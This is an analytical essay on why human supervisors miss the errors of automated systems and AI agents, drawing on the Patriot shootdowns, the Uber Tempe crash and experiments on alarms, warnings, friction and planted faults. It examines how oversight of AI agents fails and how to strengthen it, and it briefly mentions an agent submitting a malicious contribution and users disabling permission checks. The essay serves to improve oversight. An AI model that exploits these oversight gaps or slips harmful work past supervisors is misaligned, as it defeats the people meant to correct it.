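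On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the system had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, describes what happened in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, the batteries kept their launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. An AI agent's supervisor could make a similar mistake by approving "prepare the release" without knowing that the script also publishes it.

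A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, compared nine Iraqi missile attacks with about 41,000 coalition flights. A system that recognised all nine missiles but mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile would raise about 41 false alarms, and only 18% of its alarms would be true. This is only an illustration, because most flights never came near a Patriot, but it shows how accurate the classification had to be. The board found that crews had learned to trust largely automatic software designed for heavy missile attacks, and it recommended giving operators more control. More control would help crews only if they also had better information or more time.

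### Tempe: a distracted operator and a late warning

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

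| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changes the classification several times and fails to predict her path | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises a likely collision and starts a one-second delay | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Delay continues | Looks up |
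| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and begins to slow the car | |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Takes hold of the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so Herzberg was about 4 metres away when the alert sounded. The operator braked after the impact. Drivers in simulators have needed more than a second just to release the accelerator.

Uber's engineers had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. It gave the system time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the system did not alert her during that second, so she could use it to take over only if she was already watching. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving.

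The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, which was streaming a television programme. Contributing factors included Uber's weak supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed the camera recordings that would have revealed the distraction.

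The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. The operator was distracted, but her employer had designed a job in which the car gave no warning until it was too late.

### Hindsight and selection

Once people know how an accident ended, the signs that pointed to it stand out. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them an outcome. Those who were told an outcome judged it more likely than those who were not. A reader who knows that the Royal Majesty ran aground will notice the letters "DR" at once, but the officers saw them among many other readings during a day and a half when the ship seemed to be on course. The safety researcher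 Sidney Dekker therefore urges investigators to ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time.

Investigating only accidents creates a separate problem, selection bias, even when the investigator is perfectly fair. Suppose officers skip the comparison with a second receiver on 900 of 1,000 voyages, and 9 of those 900 end in accidents. They make the comparison on the other 100, and 1 of those ends in an accident. Investigators would find that officers had skipped the comparison in 90% of accidents, even though the accident rate is 1% either way. To learn whether skipping it is dangerous, they would also need to study voyages without accidents.

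Successful detections seldom get an official report, although the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which a software maintainer rejected an agent's malicious contribution. Many other detections may have gone unrecorded because the person who spotted the problem went back to work.

Interviews leave out different cases. A developer can say that she approved a request without reading it, but she can't describe a fault she never noticed. If she gradually became less careful without realising it, she will sincerely tell an interviewer that she reads everything. The interviewees were also mostly experienced users willing to discuss their work, and people who had never thought about how they supervise an agent were probably less likely to volunteer.

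An employer could recover some of the missing cases by picking a few runs at random each week, including those that seemed to go well. An interviewer would ask the supervisor on the day of the run what she had checked and why, before either of them knew whether the agent's work was sound. The interviewer would then compare her answers with the log and an independent review of the code.

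## Tests of warnings, interfaces and training

If supervisors miss an agent's errors, their employer could change the alerts, warn them about the agent, make approval take more effort, or have them practice catching failures. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, but seldom with AI agents. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious will lead them to reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, and any remedy may take time from their other work. Few experiments measure all of these effects.

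### Alarms that state how likely a fault is

The shop's refund alert either sounds or stays silent, although the monitor behind it scores every action. A graded alarm passes on some of that information, for instance by showing yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one.

Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested this idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants tracked a target by hand and also judged from four numbers whether a signal was present. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, using colours or a synthetic voice. The experimenters found that graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks and make better decisions, without necessarily adding to their load.

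The refund example shows where the gain could come from. Suppose actions that pass the higher criterion get a red alert and those that pass only the lower one get a yellow alert:

| | Actions | Harmful actions | A check pays if an overlooked harm costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 34 | 14 | about 2.5 checks |
| Yellow | 82 | 4 | about 20 checks |
| Silent | 884 | 2 | about 440 checks |

If preventing one harm is worth the effort of 10 checks, a developer with the plain alert should check all 116 flagged actions. She prevents 18 harms, worth 180 checks, for a net gain of 64 checks. With the graded alert, she should check only the red actions, and her net gain rises to 106. If preventing one harm is worth 50 checks, she should check both colours, and the grades only help her decide which to check first.

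In a 2014 experiment, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded and on-off alarms while people also did a second task. People trusted the graded alarm more, complied with it more often and did better on both tasks. When they could check alerts against the raw data, they handled alerts better with either alarm. Being able to check worsened performance on the second task only for people with the on-off alarm.

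Graded alerts do not always help. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a third alert level in their simulated cockpit, and Zhou's screeners, given a graded version of the best alarm, did worse than that alarm would have done alone. Grading can also teach people to ignore the lower grade. If the developer stops opening yellow alerts because 95% of them are false, she misses four more harmful actions, just as she would if the shop had raised its criterion.

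### Telling people how often an alarm is right

An employer could tell supervisors an alert's predictive value instead of changing the alert. Schuler tested this with volunteers who did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them look for threats in images. Some received figures for how likely the aid was to be right, and others learned this from experience. Those with the figures adjusted their behaviour slightly faster.

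The advantage was probably small because the volunteers got feedback after every trial and learned much the same thing from it. A developer gets such feedback on the alerts she checks but hardly any on the actions that raised no alert. A figure for those actions, such as "1 in 440 is harmful", would be more useful to her, but the shop can calculate it only by auditing them.

People who know how good an alarm is may not use that knowledge to catch more problems. Schuler's volunteers gave up some accuracy in finding threats so they could focus more on tracking. This could be a sensible use of their time, but it would count as a failure in an evaluation based only on missed threats.

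### Showing the AI's uncertainty

An uncertainty display shows how sure the system is about the case at hand, whereas a predictive value describes an alarm's average quality. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports how well the 30 pharmacists in Kim and colleagues' experiment checked medicine bottles. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and another 100 with an AI aid. For half of the pharmacists, the aid showed only whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. For the others, it also showed a bar chart of the probabilities from 50 repeated predictions.

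| Bottle and AI advice | Correct without AI | Correct with plain AI | Correct with uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI says reject (22 bottles) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says accept (2 bottles) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI says accept (60 bottles) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI says reject (16 bottles) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The figures without AI are averages over all wrong drugs and all right drugs, and they come from a different set of bottles.

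Pharmacists with the plain aid accepted about 2.3 wrong drugs and rejected 3.5 right ones per 100 bottles. With the chart, they accepted 1.2 and rejected 5.7. Treating each group as a single detector gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.0 with the plain aid and 3.1 with the chart, while the criterion falls from about 0.2 to −0.1. The chart seems to have made pharmacists more willing to reject a bottle but not much better at telling right drugs from wrong ones. RoboLeader's reports of how old its information was may have caused a similar general doubt.

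Being more willing to reject can still be worthwhile. In the experiment, the chart prevented about one acceptance of a wrong drug for every two extra rejections of a right one. If only 2% of bottles held the wrong drug and pharmacists behaved the same way, there would be about 32 extra rejections for each wrong acceptance prevented. That would probably still be worthwhile, because a wrong drug can kill a patient, while a needless rejection usually just leads to a second look.

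Lester and colleagues conclude that the chart protects against advice to accept a wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the conclusion rests on a comparison of 25 correct judgements out of 30 with 23 out of 30. Kim and colleagues report that the chart showed high certainty when the AI wrongly accepted a drug, so it gave pharmacists no particular reason to doubt those two bottles. An uncertainty display can help when the AI's certainty is low, but it will not help people distinguish a wrong acceptance made with high certainty from a correct one.

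Pharmacists with the chart were also faster than those with the plain aid. When the AI correctly rejected a drug, for example, they took 5.4 seconds instead of 6.3. But they were about seven years younger on average, so the chart may not be why they were faster.

### Warnings that an AI makes mistakes

A general warning takes almost no effort to add, and it is close to the approach in Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings. Participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. Its answer was correct for 50 samples and wrong for the other 10, which all had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants then sorted 25 samples without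 the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

| Experiment | Group | Errors on the AI's weak spot, AI on | Errors on the same kind of sample, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | No information | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% of recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% of recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
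| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment gives the best evidence that a warning works. In the first, the "20% wrong" group differed reliably from the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the difference in results between the two wordings could easily be due to chance.

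The third experiment also tested people working without the AI. These unaided participants misjudged 4% of the samples in the AI's weak spot, while warned participants misjudged 32%. Over all 60 samples, the warned group made about twice as many errors as the unaided group. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning did reduce the bias people carried over afterwards, since the warned group no longer differed reliably from the unaided one. But the warned group did not differ reliably from the unwarned group either, so this experiment adds little to the second on that point.

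Not knowing that the AI made mistakes explains only some of the participants' errors. In the third experiment, 85% of warned participants said they had noticed mistakes by the AI, and on average they estimated its error rate at 20%, close to the true 17%. Even if the other 15% followed every wrong recommendation, they would account for less than half of the group's errors. Like the programmers who knew their automatic checks were incomplete, these participants knew that the AI made mistakes but did not reliably recognise individual ones.

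The warnings had no clear effect on accuracy when the AI was right. But the task was easy and participants had nothing else to do, so they could easily take a second look. Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read a warning about bias were less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair.

### Making people think before they accept advice

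Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think about a case before they can accept advice on it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. One version made participants ask for the AI's advice, another made them wait for it, and a third made them choose before seeing it.

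Participants relied on wrong advice less with these designs than when they saw the AI's recommendation and explanation straight away. But they gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, and they may not be the people an employer is most concerned about.

Later experiments with the third version, in which people judge first, have had mixed results. The veterinary radiologists who did this hardly used the AI, even when it was right, while the pathology experts still moved about halfway towards its estimates. Another approach is to leave out the recommendation. Lester and colleagues cite a study by Gajos and Lena Mamykina in which people made better decisions whether they saw a recommendation with an explanation or only the explanation. But they learned only when they saw the explanation alone,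 presumably because they had to work out the answer themselves.

The dislike matters because supervisors can often switch a safeguard off, as many Claude Code users already do with permission checks. If each of the refund alert's 116 warnings imposed a 30-second wait, the developer would wait nearly an hour in total, and she could use that time to work on her report instead of looking at the code. A shop would do better to reserve forced thinking for a few consequential actions and to ask for an answer that requires checking the facts, such as the amount the customer originally paid.

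### Practice with failures

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether seeing an aid fail affects people more than reading that it can. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the others learned only that it might make mistakes. The experimenters then recorded how much of the relevant data participants looked up before accepting a diagnosis.

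People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, but they still did not check everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed it, and they tended to be those who had checked little. The experiment had few participants, so it is much stronger evidence that the training increases checking than that it prevents errors. It also does not show how long the effect lasts.

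The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also caught more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed. They may have gained more from learning which kinds of test reveal defects than from learning that the agent could fail. Supervisor training could therefore present the agent's past mistakes, each with the check that would have exposed it.

### Planted faults

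Airports keep up this kind of practice during ordinary work. Threat image projection software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and their employer can measure what share they catch, which would be impossible with real threats alone because they are too rare.

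A 2007 series of laboratory experiments by Jeremy Wolfe's group supports the first two uses. The researchers tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts of searches with frequent targets and full feedback did work. They made people more willing to report a target, and this lasted through a longer stretch with rare targets and no feedback. The bursts didn't improve people's ability to tell targets from other items, so an employer who used them should expect more false alarms as well as fewer misses.

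An employer who planted faults in an agent's work would have to make sure that a missed one did no harm, as Anthropic did by using a dangerous command that could not run. The supervisor should learn the result at once, so that she does not mistake a real fault for a test and ignore it. The planted faults would also have to resemble the agent's own mistakes. If they are all crude deletions, the supervisor may become very good at spotting those without getting better at noticing a payment to the wrong account.

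Planted faults also take time to produce a useful estimate of the catch rate. If a developer catches 14 of 20, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. At two planted faults a week, even this rough estimate would take ten weeks, and the agent might change in the meantime.

### Keeping attention on a running agent

Supervisors can also lose track of an agent while they wait for it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* describes Sidecar, a chat panel beside a running agent. A second AI model reads the agent's work and lists decisions that the user's instructions left open, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas to explore. The user can ask the panel questions without affecting the agent.

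Sixteen employees of a large technology company each built two small web tools or made two sets of videos, one with Sidecar and one without. A typical wait lasted a little over a minute.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling of fragmented attention (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
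| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants in the study said Sidecar had helped them notice unwanted decisions during a run, and one described stepping in when the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted. These reports are promising, because the developer's double refund began with something nobody had specified. But the researchers did not plant errors or count how many the participants missed, so the study did not measure error detection.

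Time spent on the agent's tab is a poor substitute for such a count. Many participants watched Sidecar instead of the code in the main chat, so a decision missing from Sidecar's list might get less attention than it would without Sidecar. The second model also works from the agent's output, including the agent's account of its reasoning, and may accept the same misreading. The redesigned action traces had a related weakness, since people who used them became more confident in wrong answers.

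The higher mental demand is another drawback, since Sidecar gives people more to take in, whereas the shortened spoken alerts for drones reduced the amount. A developer with a report to write may not want to spend every wait thinking about the agent. Sidecar kept participants away from e-mail and shopping, but they had no other assigned work, so the study didn't test how much it would hinder someone with a deadline.

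Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent*, built an agent that gives no cues while its estimates are uncertain. Players wore a headset and shot at enemy ships in a mixed fleet. The agent inferred which ships a player regarded as enemies from the player's shots and, in one version, also from brain signals recorded as the player looked at each ship. It began to highlight ships, mainly the four most likely enemies, only when its estimates clearly separated likely enemies from the rest.

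In a live test, the version with brain signals came to mark four real enemies reliably in 99% of rounds, but this took an average of 75 seconds in a two-minute round. Li and colleagues emphasise that players using this version improved during the session, from 0.077 to 0.108 enemies hit per second. Players with no agent hit more both at the start (0.112) and at the end (0.126). They improved less, but the published standard errors suggest that the difference in improvement could be due to chance. Players with perfect cues hit the fewest, so either the groups differed in skill or the cues hindered play.

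The test did not compare this agent with one that always gave cues, so it cannot show whether withholding them helped. The number of enemies hit also does not show how often a wrong cue led someone to shoot a friendly ship. Withholding alerts would create an ambiguity that the game does not have, because a player without cues keeps looking for enemies, while a developer who sees no alert will usually assume the monitor found no problem. A monitor that cannot judge an action should therefore display "not assessed" instead of nothing.

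### Can better design repair oversight?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argues that such policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and shifting responsibility from the institution to the human overseer. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their planned form of oversight works.

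The warning experiments illustrate his concern. Warned participants knew that the AI made mistakes, which is what a rule about awareness might require, and still followed about a third of its wrong recommendations. But the same experiment is evidence against the general claim that people are unable to do the job. Participants without the AI judged 96% of those samples correctly, so people had the ability but did not always use it when they saw a recommendation. Wiczorek and Manzey's graded alarms also show that a change in design can improve how people handle alerts without harming their other work.

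Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put more of the blame on design. They argue that current agents weaken their human supervisors by flooding them with information and approval requests and giving them fewer chances to practise their own skills. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which companies that train AI systems on human feedback end up using the judgements of inattentive people. They say developers should add friction at important moments and help users regain their understanding of what an agent is doing, while employers should rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their expertise.

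Short experiments can't show whether skills erode over months. The closest result above is the bias that people kept after the AI was turned off. Minutes later, unwarned participants still misjudged 24% of the samples in the AI's weak spot, down from 35%, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI. This shows that people can adopt an AI's mistake, but it doesn't show that they lost a skill.

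The evidence for the proposed remedies is also uneven. Friction reduced reliance on wrong advice in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but people disliked it. Sidecar resembles the kind of interface that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for keeping users aware of what an agent is doing, but nobody has shown that it helps people catch more errors. Passi also took part in the developer interviews and laboratory fieldwork described earlier, so those studies do not independently support the paper's diagnosis.

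Langer and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as something to specify and test for a particular system and setting. For the refund agent, a specification might require the developer to catch at least 80% of planted payment faults, wrongly refuse at most 5% of sound changes, and spend at most an hour a day on checks. This would be hard to verify, because even if she caught all 14 faults in a test of 14, the shop could only just be 95% confident that her true catch rate was above 80%.

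Such a test answers Green's objection only if the shop is willing to act when she fails it. The shop would then have to change the alerts and test again, remove the agent's access to payments, or stop using the agent for refunds. If it kept the agent running and still named her as the safeguard, her approval would have the same effect that Green attributes to oversight rules.
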